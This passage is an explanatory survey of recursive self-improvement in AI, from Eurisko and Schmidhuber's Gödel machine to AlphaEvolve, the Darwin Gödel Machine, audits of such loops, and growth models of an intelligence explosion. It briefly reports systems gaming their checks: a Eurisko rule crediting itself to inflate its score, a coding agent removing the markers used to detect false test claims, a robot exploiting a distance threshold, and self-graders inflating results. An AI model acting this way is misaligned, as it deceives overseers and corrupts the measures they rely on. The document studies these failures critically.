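To judge a rule, Eurisko had to apply it and observe the results. Lenat's report *The Nature of Heuristics* (1981) points out that few fields allow this without human help. A program might propose promising experiments in molecular biology, but it could not carry them out. It could get results on its own in mathematics, programming and games. It could also record its own runs and track how its heuristics performed.

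In 1981 Lenat entered a fleet that Eurisko had helped to design in a national tournament for Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of warships. According to the journalist George Johnson, the program won easily, using principles it had discovered "with some help from its inventor". Lenat had regularly gone through its results and removed rules he thought were bad. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reported that three experiments with Eurisko had produced some new designs for microelectronic devices.

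One of the first rules Eurisko created added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, and soon had nearly the highest possible worth score. Rules could alter any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat added a small amount of code that the rest of the program could not change. Another new rule recommended deleting every rule the program had created, and was one of the first to be deleted.

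Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown explained in 1984 why AM had worked and why Eurisko was so much harder to build. AM made discoveries by changing short programs written in Lisp, a programming language close to mathematics, so a small change to a useful program often produced another useful idea. For example, a short program can check whether two lists are equal by comparing their items one by one. If a change removes the comparison, the program checks only whether the lists are the same length, which leads to the idea of number.

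Heuristics took up much longer pieces of Lisp, and small changes nearly always ruined them. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown describe how they got round this by inventing a language that splits a heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, such as when to apply the rule and what it should do. Changing one slot usually gives a rule that at least makes sense.

This also suggests why Eurisko stalled. People had designed its slots, and a new subject might need different ones. Lenat and Brown saw the lack of an automatic way to find suitable representations as a serious bottleneck, and they were trying to get Eurisko to extend its own set of slots. In 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to give computers common-sense knowledge, most of which people entered by hand.

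The evidence that Eurisko learned to learn consists mainly of its discoveries. Lenat (1983) gives dozens of examples from many fields, including new heuristics. But these examples do not show whether the later heuristics were better than Lenat's original ones at finding further heuristics. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, yet "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

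### Evolution applied to itself

Eurisko was one of the sources for Jürgen Schmidhuber's thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), which he wrote as a student in Munich. He argued that no small set of learning methods is enough for every situation. A system should therefore treat each problem as at least two problems: solving it and improving the strategies it uses to solve it. It should then improve the way it improves those strategies, and so on.

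One of Schmidhuber's designs used *genetic programming*, in which a computer tests many programs, keeps the best, and alters and combines them to make new ones. People normally write the rules for altering and combining. He had other programs do the altering and combining, and the computer evolved those programs by the same method. Further levels of programs evolved the levels below them.

The difficulty is computing time. Suppose it takes one second to test an ordinary program, and 1,000 such tests to judge one method of altering programs. To judge a method of altering those methods, the computer might have to try 1,000 of them, which would take a million seconds, or more than 11 days. Each extra level multiplies the time again.

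The thesis also included a simple programming language that could extend itself. Schmidhuber admitted that his few results with it did not show concrete cases of self-reference, and that the computers of the time were far too weak for this approach.

In *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, Schmidhuber nevertheless calls the thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI" and contrasts it with Good's "informal remarks" of 1965. Good indeed gave no algorithm, while Schmidhuber described a procedure that could in principle run at any number of levels.

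Eurisko is a more serious rival, since its rules were changing other rules several years before Schmidhuber's thesis. Schmidhuber later described Lenat's program as human-assisted and non-autonomous, which is fair given how often Lenat stepped in. Schmidhuber's claim to be first is therefore reasonable for a design meant to run without human help. But he was not the first to build a program that changed its own rules, and the thesis did not show that his design produced recursive gains.

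### Meta-learning with a fixed outer loop

Most of what researchers now call meta-learning is more modest. A program learns a single task in an inner loop, while another procedure in an outer loop uses the results from many tasks to adjust how the program learns. In 2001 Schmidhuber's former student Sepp Hochreiter trained a network that learned quadratic functions faster than backpropagation, the standard training method. A 2017 method called *model-agnostic meta-learning* looks for starting settings from which a neural network can learn a new task in a few steps.

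People write the outer loop, the procedure that improves the program's learning, and it does not change as the program becomes a better learner. Similarly, Harlow chose the problems while his monkeys learned how to learn. The program's gains also depend on new tasks being similar to those it trained on.

Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, reserves the term "true metalearning" for programs whose learning method is written in a language that can express any computation, and which can change that method in any computable way. This excludes ordinary transfer and systems that adjust only a few settings. Schmidhuber still surrounds the changeable code with a framework that keeps only useful changes, so some standard of usefulness has to come from outside that code.

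### Keeping the changes that pay

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber built programs that he called *self-modifying policies*. A policy is whatever determines a program's next action. In these programs, the actions include changing the policy itself, so the program can change how it makes later changes.

A rule called the *success-story algorithm* decides which changes survive. From time to time, it looks back and keeps a change only if the program has since earned reward faster than it did over any longer period that the rule is still tracking. If *R(t)* is the total reward up to time *t*, and the surviving changes happened at times *v₁*, *v₂* and so on, they must satisfy

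R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < (R(t) − R(v₂))/(t − v₂) < …

Suppose a program has earned 100 points in 1,000 steps. It made one change at step 600, when it had 40 points, and another at step 800, when it had 75. Since step 600 it has averaged 0.15 points a step, above its lifetime average of 0.1, so the rule keeps the first change. Since step 800 it has averaged 0.125, which is better than its lifetime average but worse than its average since step 600, so the rule undoes the second change.

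In a 1997 experiment, two simulated agents had to find their way to a goal in a world with two keys and two doors. The first to arrive got 5 points and the other got 3. By changing only their own policies, they reduced the number of steps per trial from about 300,000 to 5,000.

This 60-fold gain shows that the agents became much better at the task, but not necessarily at improving themselves. Reward can also rise by luck or because the environment has become easier, and the success-story algorithm may then keep a useless change. The possible gains in this task were limited, because no agent could beat the shortest route.

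### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber then designed a program that would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine starts with:

- a program for dealing with its surroundings, which need not be very good
- a *utility function*, which measures how much reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life
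- axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what it knows about its surroundings
- a *proof searcher*, which looks for useful changes and for proofs that they are useful

The machine rewrites itself when it proves that

expected utility of making this change now > expected utility of keeping the current code and continuing to search

The second option, waiting, includes every better change that the machine might find later. If waiting were better, a machine with consistent axioms could not prove the statement. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal, though this is relative to the machine's axioms and resources.

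The machine can rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher. It can even replace its utility function, but only if it proves that doing so is better according to the old one. Each proof must also cover a change's effects on all later changes. Because one proof covers every level, the machine avoids the endless series of levels in the 1987 thesis.

The same requirement makes the machine impractical. The initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, giving much less to longer ones. If the programming language has 60 instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, the search takes more than 10³⁵ times as long as running that program directly. The machine could speed up its searcher, but it would first have to use the slow version to prove that the faster one was better.

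Better theorem provers would help, but the machine would still need axioms about the world that are accurate enough to prove what will happen. The proof may be easy for a simple change, such as making one subroutine twice as fast, but it is much harder to prove that a robot will earn more reward over several years if it changes millions of connections in its neural network.

Some useful changes can't be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine must ignore improvements that depend on them. Schmidhuber replied that if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt improvements without a proof, by trying them and seeing whether they work. According to Zhang and colleagues, builders of practical self-improving systems have likewise replaced proofs with statistical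 tests.

### The bootstrap fallacy

By 2007, many AI researchers believed that no machine could keep improving itself without limit, and they called the opposite view the *bootstrap fallacy*. The computer scientist John Storrs Hall reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Self-improving AI* (2007).

The main argument against unlimited self-improvement was that researchers had been trying to achieve it for half a century, and every system had "run out of steam". Hall thought AM and Eurisko had come closest. Animals also seem to have fixed limits, and a chimpanzee will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. People learn rapidly in childhood and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world.

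A learner can generalise from a few examples because of the assumptions it makes, known as its *inductive bias*. Strong assumptions make learning fast but only on certain kinds of problem, while weak ones make it too slow for large problems. Bateson similarly pointed out that learned expectations help only when they are right.

Hall offered evolution as a counterexample. It also builds new things by searching, and each new structure gives it more possibilities to search. By the reasoning that explains AM's failure, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. Since it did not, there may be some way to keep a search manageable as its products become more complex, and programmers might be able to copy it.

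Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, and found the example of the scientific community the most convincing. A single scientist may get stuck in one way of thinking and eventually dies, but science as a whole keeps finding new approaches. If people can build a machine as intelligent as a human, they can build many and have them work as a scientific community.

The history of science shows that learning can go on for centuries, but not that each advance makes the next one easier. As with Adams's figures, much of the growth may be due to an increase in the number of researchers.

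Hall expected any takeoff to be slower than some writers feared, because it would need a community of machines as capable as research scientists. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Instead, programming became one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems did well, and recent self-improving systems change themselves mainly by programming.

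### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Earlier systems altered code more or less at random or by hand-written rules. Large language models improved on this because they can read a program and suggest a sensible change.

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores each version. Gemini language models suggest changes, and the system runs and scores the new versions, then uses the best ones as examples when requesting more changes.

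AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's work of 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that freed up an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. It made one of the operations used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

AlphaEvolve thus helped to train the models it runs on, the kind of loop Good had in mind. But the gain was small, and if each generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations. AlphaEvolve also does not rewrite its own search procedure. Liu and colleagues classify it as a system that improves its outputs rather than itself.

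The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia, Sakana AI and other institutions presented the same month, does change its own code. It starts with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands. Each round works as follows:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
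2. A language model looks at the tasks that agent failed and suggests an improvement.
3. The agent edits its own code to make the change.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive also keeps weaker agents, because a change that lowers the score at first may lead to a better agent later. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to compare several solutions before choosing one.

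The language model and the rules for choosing and testing agents stayed the same throughout. The design also assumes that agents that are better at programming are better at improving their own programs. This is plausible, but later work on a related system, the Huxley Gödel Machine, found that an agent's score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do.

Like Eurisko, the system could cheat. The researchers tried to use it to stop agents from falsely claiming that they had run tests. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims.

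### Systems that also change the improver

More recent systems change more of their own improvement process. Hyperagents can edit both the agent that solves tasks and the agent that creates new versions. MetaRSI-v1 also revises the policies that control how it changes its data, code and models.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, collected results from many of these systems. In several cases, gains on the tasks that guided the changes were much larger than gains elsewhere:

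| System | What changes | Result on the tasks that guided the changes | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendel Gödel Machine | A coding agent's own code | 50.8% to 93.2% | Gains of 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other sets of programming problems |
| ECG-RSI | The data and methods used to train a model that reads heart recordings | Errors fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds | Gains of 13.07, then 3.01, then 0.38 points |
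| RRSI, with its safeguards against narrow gains switched off | The code around a language model | Highest score of any version tested, 92.8 | 40.3, within a point of the original |

The Mendel Gödel Machine has the strongest result of the three because its final agent was clearly better on problems that were not used to evolve it. But less than a third of its 42-point gain carried over to those problems.

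In a robotics study, a system accepted changes only after they passed several tests, but the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. One test counted the robot as reaching an object if it came within a certain distance, and the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance. People had to repair the system about twice for every change it accepted.

Some systems also improve their own graders, which adds the risk of inflated scores. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves graders along with the agents they grade, and checks each new grader against fixed answers or human judgments. When the scoring panel included its own grader, its program for writing proofs appeared to outperform one designed by people. Without that grader, the two programs scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08.

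### Better products and better improvers

Chen and colleagues examined how often published tests can distinguish a better improver from a merely better product. They searched for papers on recursive self-improvement up to 17 October 2026 and found 114 that ran a loop and reported results. In 90 of them, the authors described their own system as recursively self-improving.

Of these 90 studies, 81 tested the final system on something beyond the tasks that guided its development, but only 54 clearly tested it on tasks that had not been used to choose it. Only 20 ran the whole loop more than once and tested the results each time.

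Repeated runs matter because luck alone can look like progress. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes that make no difference, and the scores vary at random. If it accepts every change that sets a new record, it will accept about four on average, and its reported score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations.

Even a real gain does not show that the improver has become better, because some systems are easier to improve than others. Chen and colleagues give the example of two systems that both score zero. Any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If an old improver works on the first and a new one on the second, the new improver will seem eight times as good, although the two improvers are identical.

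The solution is a *swap test*, which compares old and new improvers from the same starting point, as MetaRSI-v1 did. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some relevant comparison, and nearly all of these favoured the new method. But only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with matched resources. Another seven compared a loop that could change its improver with one that could not, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. This shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but the two loops soon end up working on different systems.

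The four studies give some support to the idea that improvers can improve, with important limits:

- MetaRSI-v1's updated improver did better than the original.
- Sivia, which revises an agent's skills, did better with a learned method of updating them than with its initial method.
- STOP, a program that improves code and then applies itself to its own code, became a better improver with GPT-4 but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.
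- MASS used a later version of its model to improve how a group of agents worked together. It did better according to AI judges, but did not improve on two benchmarks that check answers by running code.

The audit's main figures may be somewhat too favorable. An AI assistant first assessed each paper, and a person independently assessed a random sample of 30. A third reader sided with the person in 174 of the 177 disagreements. Among the self-described recursive systems in the checked sample, 45% used properly separate test tasks rather than 60%, and 14% tested repeated runs rather than 22%. The count of four is more reliable because an independent reviewer assessed every study that claimed a better improver.

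The results also come mostly from fields where computers can check the answers, such as programming, which made up 72% of the 90 studies. Lenat had noticed the same restriction in 1981. Chen and colleagues conclude that most studies lack the tests that would show whether the loops work.

### What nobody has yet shown

In their November 2026 roadmap, Liu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether gains in the improver can compound over many generations and keep accelerating AI progress.

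As systems become more complex, checking that a change is safe to keep may take more time and resources. Liu and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure the size of each gain, the time and resources it took, and whether it carries over to other fields.

They found similar gaps in more specialised work. AI systems for scientific research can save useful methods and apply them to later problems, but there is little work on using that experience to improve how the systems devise research strategies. Groups of agents can share what they learn, but they did not consistently do better than agents working alone with the same total resources.

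To show that gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over many generations and find that each new improver's advantage over the previous one kept growing, after accounting for the resources used to make it. If each new improver were 2 points better than the one before, progress would be steady but would not compound.

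## What makes self-improvement speed up, level off or explode

Progress accelerates only if the improver gets better faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Since 1985, researchers have modelled this relationship mostly with versions of a single equation.

### One equation and three kinds of growth

The simple growth equation is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here, A is an AI system's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and p is the growth exponent. If capability quadruples, the speed doubles when p is 0.5, quadruples when p is 1, and rises eightfold when p is 1.5.

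The table shows how long growth takes when capability starts at 1 and k is 1.

| p | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 1,000 | Time to reach 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 61 | 1,998 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.37 | 1.94 | 1.998 |

At p = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. At p = 1, every doubling takes the same time, as in Korzybski's formula. At p = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, and capability becomes infinite at time 2.

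None of the three curves levels off. Even at p = 0.5, capability eventually passes any level. A ceiling needs an extra term that holds growth back more and more as capability rises. Ord gives the standard example:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Capability then levels off at K. If K is 1,000, the extra term removes 1% of the growth when capability is 10 and half of it when capability is 500. Someone who measured only the early part of the curve would see almost exponential growth.

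### Solomonoff's computer scientists

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) modelled what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists. The cost of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that if artificial scientists doubled the size of the research community, the cost would halve every two years instead. As computers became cheaper, the same money would buy more artificial scientists.

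He used two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, with the human community counted as 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Solomonoff set the constant a at 0.173, so that a community of size 1 would double x every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2

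Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so this is close to the simple growth equation with p = 2.

The community becomes infinite in finite time at any positive rate of spending. This takes about four and a half years if a year's spending would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community, 11 years at a tenth of that spending, and about 21 and a half years at a hundredth.

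Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. After 40 years of falling prices, ten thousand such machines would cost 100 million dollars, and spending ten million a year would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later. He wrote that infinities in science usually show where the equations stop being valid, so he didn't expect growth to become infinite. But he thought the research community was very likely to grow a hundredfold, which could bring a century's worth of inventions in a single year.

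The second equation makes an explosion seem too easy, because it assumes that a community of constant size could keep halving the cost of computing every four years forever. But the chip industry has needed more and more researchers to keep up its pace.

### Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom on returns

Good's argument needed a reason to expect each machine's gains to be as large as the last one's. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers supplied a premise he called the *proportionality thesis*. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes a later version, in which an increase in intelligence among certain systems yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

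For example, suppose each system can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself. After 25 rounds, intelligence will have risen almost elevenfold. This premise fills the gap in Good's argument, but people who doubt the explosion will usually doubt the premise too. It also doesn't specify how long each round takes. If every round takes a year, intelligence grows exponentially, but by only 10% a year.

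There is also no agreed scale on which to measure a 10% increase in intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are based on the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which determines players' odds of beating one another. If a program's rating rises by the same number of points every year, its progress is linear in Elo but exponential in its odds against a fixed opponent. An ability that grows by a constant percentage on one scale need not do so on another.

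Yudkowsky thought the central issue was the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to develop larger or faster brains or better designs. Like Turing, he illustrated the threshold with a nuclear reactor, but he added figures. In the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. At that rate, the number of neutrons doubled in about 1,155 rounds, which took two minutes.

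Doubling took so long because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, and without them the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached a factor of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, because each round would have been far shorter with the same gain per round.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns shrink so fast that reinvestment is pointless. Suppose ten times as much work brings only one more unit of ability. A thousand units of work then yield three units of ability, and reinvesting these raises the yield from 3 to 3.001. In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up the economy gradually, because no single system contributes more than a tiny share of progress. In an "intelligence explosion", a system improves itself so quickly that the rest of the world can't keep up.

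He thought the explosion more likely, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence apparently did not need exponentially more natural selection. He called this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also based on how hard it was for evolution to find better brains, and engineers may find it easier or harder to improve software.

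Another reason was that human researchers have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains. Suppose researchers working at a constant speed take 18 months to double the speed of computers. If the researchers ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky did not believe the exact figures, but he thought research would clearly go faster.

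The economist Robin Hanson preferred to extrapolate from measured trends. He pointed out that the world economy had sped up suddenly a few times, such as when farming and industry arrived, and estimated that after the next such change it would double every week to month. Yudkowsky replied that people who argue from past trends each choose a different trend and get a different answer. Hanson also had a good reply, that it is very easy to invent new theories about things nobody has observed. Neither method can settle the matter without measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research and how fast that research gets harder.

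In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the two sides of the contest into one formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. If a system does all the work of improving itself, optimization power may rise in proportion to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, p is 2 and the formula leads to a singularity.

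Bostrom used the term *crossover* for the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Passing this point raises optimization power, but recalcitrance can still rise faster. His formula helps organise the argument but doesn't settle it, because both quantities are hard to measure in advance.

### When AI supplies its own researchers

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. They ask why economies keep growing even though new ideas seem to get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones proposed a model in 1995 that Ord writes as

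dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets their basic productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 50% faster. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever β is positive. Exponential progress therefore needs a research workforce that keeps growing, which in Jones's model comes from population growth.

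AI could provide it much faster. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the computing power available for research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so

L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, this is the simple growth equation with

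p = 1 + λ − β

An exponent of 1 gives steady exponential growth. We add λ to it because better software adds researchers, and subtract β because ideas get harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a different test in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked whether r, the returns to research, is above 1. It marks the same threshold. Jones's equation can be rearranged to show that

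A^β is proportional to the total of L^λ over time

Doubling the number of researchers throughout multiplies the right-hand side by 2^λ. It therefore multiplies A by 2^(λ/β), which is λ/β doublings. If research effort has long been growing at a steady percentage, cumulative effort doubles as often as the number of researchers does, so

r = λ/β

This is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which is also when p is above 1. The two numbers still measure different things, as these examples show:

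| λ | β | r | p | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.15 |

In the last row, efficiency still rises by more units every year, but its percentage growth slows down.

In this model, AI researchers become cheaper rather than more intelligent, so Ord suggests that "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name than "intelligence explosion". A million copies of an average researcher might never have an idea that one exceptional researcher would have. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

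### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson compared the growth of AI research effort with past gains in software efficiency and concluded that r could well be above 1. In later work, Davidson used a central estimate of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the estimates fall on both sides of it. Research effort and software progress are also hard to measure, so the data do not support a more precise figure.

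The pace of progress depends on the initial speed of automated research as well as on r, so progress may not be fast even if r is above 1. In the first row of the table, r is 1.2. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes about 11 months, and the first ten take seven and a half years. The curve goes to infinity only after about 15 years. If the first doubling takes a month, the first ten take seven and a half months.

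Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to combine these factors in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They guessed about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including gains from better hardware, though the explosion itself would come from software alone.

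These probabilities depend heavily on judgment. A commenter on the LessWrong version pointed out that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five AI lab employees. The commenter worried that the formal presentation would make the forecast look better supported than it was.

### Computing power and training time

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In the past, the number of AI researchers and the computing power for their experiments grew together, so estimates of r based on that period may overstate how much researchers alone contributed. Suppose efficiency doubled 1.2 times whenever both inputs doubled, and each input accounted for half of the effect. Doubling only the researchers would then produce 0.6 doublings, well below the threshold.

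Better software can partly make up for this, because it also means many experiments need less computing power. AI researchers might choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones sooner or test ideas on small models. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones. If researchers can discover these failures only by running experiments as large as the latest models, a million extra AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for computers.

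Training time is a separate problem, since a better training method is of little use until a new model has been trained with it. But developers can use some of the gain in efficiency to train faster. If each round makes training four times as efficient, they could use a factor of two to build a better model and the other factor of two to halve the training time. After five rounds, a 90-day training run would take less than three days.

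Ord notes that Eth and Davidson considered such a process but did not suggest that it could go on indefinitely. The time from one model to the next should eventually reach a minimum.

### Why a singularity needs ever shorter rounds

In the simple growth equation, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord showed in August 2026 that this is a peculiarity of the equation. One counterexample is

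dA/dt = A log A

Here log means the natural logarithm. Capability at time t is the starting value raised to the power e^t. From a starting value of 2, it reaches about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3. Capability grows much faster than exponentially but is finite at every date.

Such an equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's output rises with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, had proposed an equation of the same form in 2003. He thought it more plausible than one in which knowledge becomes infinite in a finite world. But only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, and a small rise in the difficulty of research could take growth out of that range.

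Treating self-improvement as a series of separate rounds makes a larger difference. In the simple growth equation, each tiny gain immediately helps produce the next, but a real AI system has to finish developing a successor before the successor can contribute.

Suppose each round of self-improvement takes one year and adds the square of current capability. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. The solution to the matching continuous equation, with p = 2, becomes infinite after one year. Rounds of fixed length cannot produce a singularity, however large the gains, because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount.

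Now suppose each round adds only 1 but takes half as long as the last. Capability reaches 2 after one year, 3 after a year and a half, and 4 after a year and three quarters. Infinitely many rounds fit into two years, so capability becomes infinite at the two-year mark, even though every round adds the same amount.

Ord's theorem makes the contrast exact. A process of separate rounds reaches a singularity if it meets two conditions, and otherwise it does not:

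- The lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds.
- Capability would pass every level if the rounds went on forever.

Even if each round of self-improvement is shorter than the last, there is a singularity only if the total length of all the rounds is finite. If the rounds last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total has no limit. If round n lasts 1/n^1.01 years instead, which is only slightly shorter, the total is finite.

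But that total is about 100 years. If the gains per round are small, capability will stay modest for most of that century before becoming infinite. A process with fixed one-year rounds and huge gains would never reach a singularity, but it would be far more dangerous during that century. So whether a model contains a singularity is a poor guide to how much warning people would get.

Doubling times can also be misleading. If the gain from each round of improvement keeps growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero even though every round still takes a year. Ord therefore recommends directly measuring how long each round takes, its generation time, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report it.

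Ord doubts that generation times can shrink to zero because of how long the individual steps take. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the main phase of a model's training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but such rewrites would probably soon stop helping if the model stayed the same. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes linear if each round adds a fixed amount and exponential if each adds a fixed percentage.

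Some measures could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. One measure of reliability, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, becomes infinite if the system reaches 100% accuracy on a set of tasks, even though it may be unable to do anything else. By contrast, choosing between a scale and its logarithm does not affect whether there is a singularity, because if one rises without limit, so does the other.

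Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a similar conclusion about delays. He defines a "reproduction number", much like the one epidemiologists use for diseases:

reproduction number = (gain in research ability × share that survives development) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

If the reproduction number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. In the economists' equation, the reproduction number equals λ/β, which is r, if the whole gain survives and there is no delay.

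In Burtsev's basic model, more money or computing power speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number. A self-amplifying loop can therefore begin while progress is still slow. An improvement's effect can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, however much research a company does. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes three months, the effect grows by at most 50% every three months.

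The number can also fall back below 1 as research gets harder, so a self-amplifying period may be temporary. It can be above 1 for a whole industry even if it is below 1 for every company. Suppose each of two companies passes on 0.7 of an improvement to its own next cycle and 0.4 to its rival's. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they turn each unit of improvement into 1.1. Tests inside one company could therefore miss a loop that runs through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs.

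### Chollet: science has not exploded

The AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, argued against the idea in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that science already improves itself, because scientists build better instruments and computers, which help them do more science. The number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, but in his view the rate of important discoveries has stayed roughly constant.

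He gave several reasons. The easiest discoveries come first, and larger groups of researchers find it harder to coordinate. When one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. He also argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, so a more powerful brain on its own might achieve little.

Yudkowsky accepts something close to the main observation. He writes in a footnote that he suspects exponentially growing investment in science brings a roughly constant amount of progress each year in many fields, though he blames social causes. His best reply is that scientists have always worked with the same kind of brain. They could improve their tools but not their memory, speed or way of thinking, while AIs doing research might improve all of these in themselves.

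The observation also fits the economists' model at any value of r. If each doubling of software efficiency counts as one unit of progress and research effort grows exponentially, Jones's equation gives steady, linear progress whether r is 0.5 or 2. Progress sustains itself only if each unit adds enough research ability to produce the next. Scientific progress could not sustain itself when it did little to increase the supply of scientists. Chollet's evidence therefore shows that research has diminishing returns, but not that they would outweigh research labour that grows with every improvement.

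His point about the environment is harder to answer, especially in fields where progress depends on slow experiments. It applies less to software research, where a computer can run many of the tests.

### Thorstad: the burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered. An intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating over a long range, which is rare. He thought Chalmers and Bostrom had not shown why self-improving AI would sustain such growth, and that there were good reasons to expect it would not.

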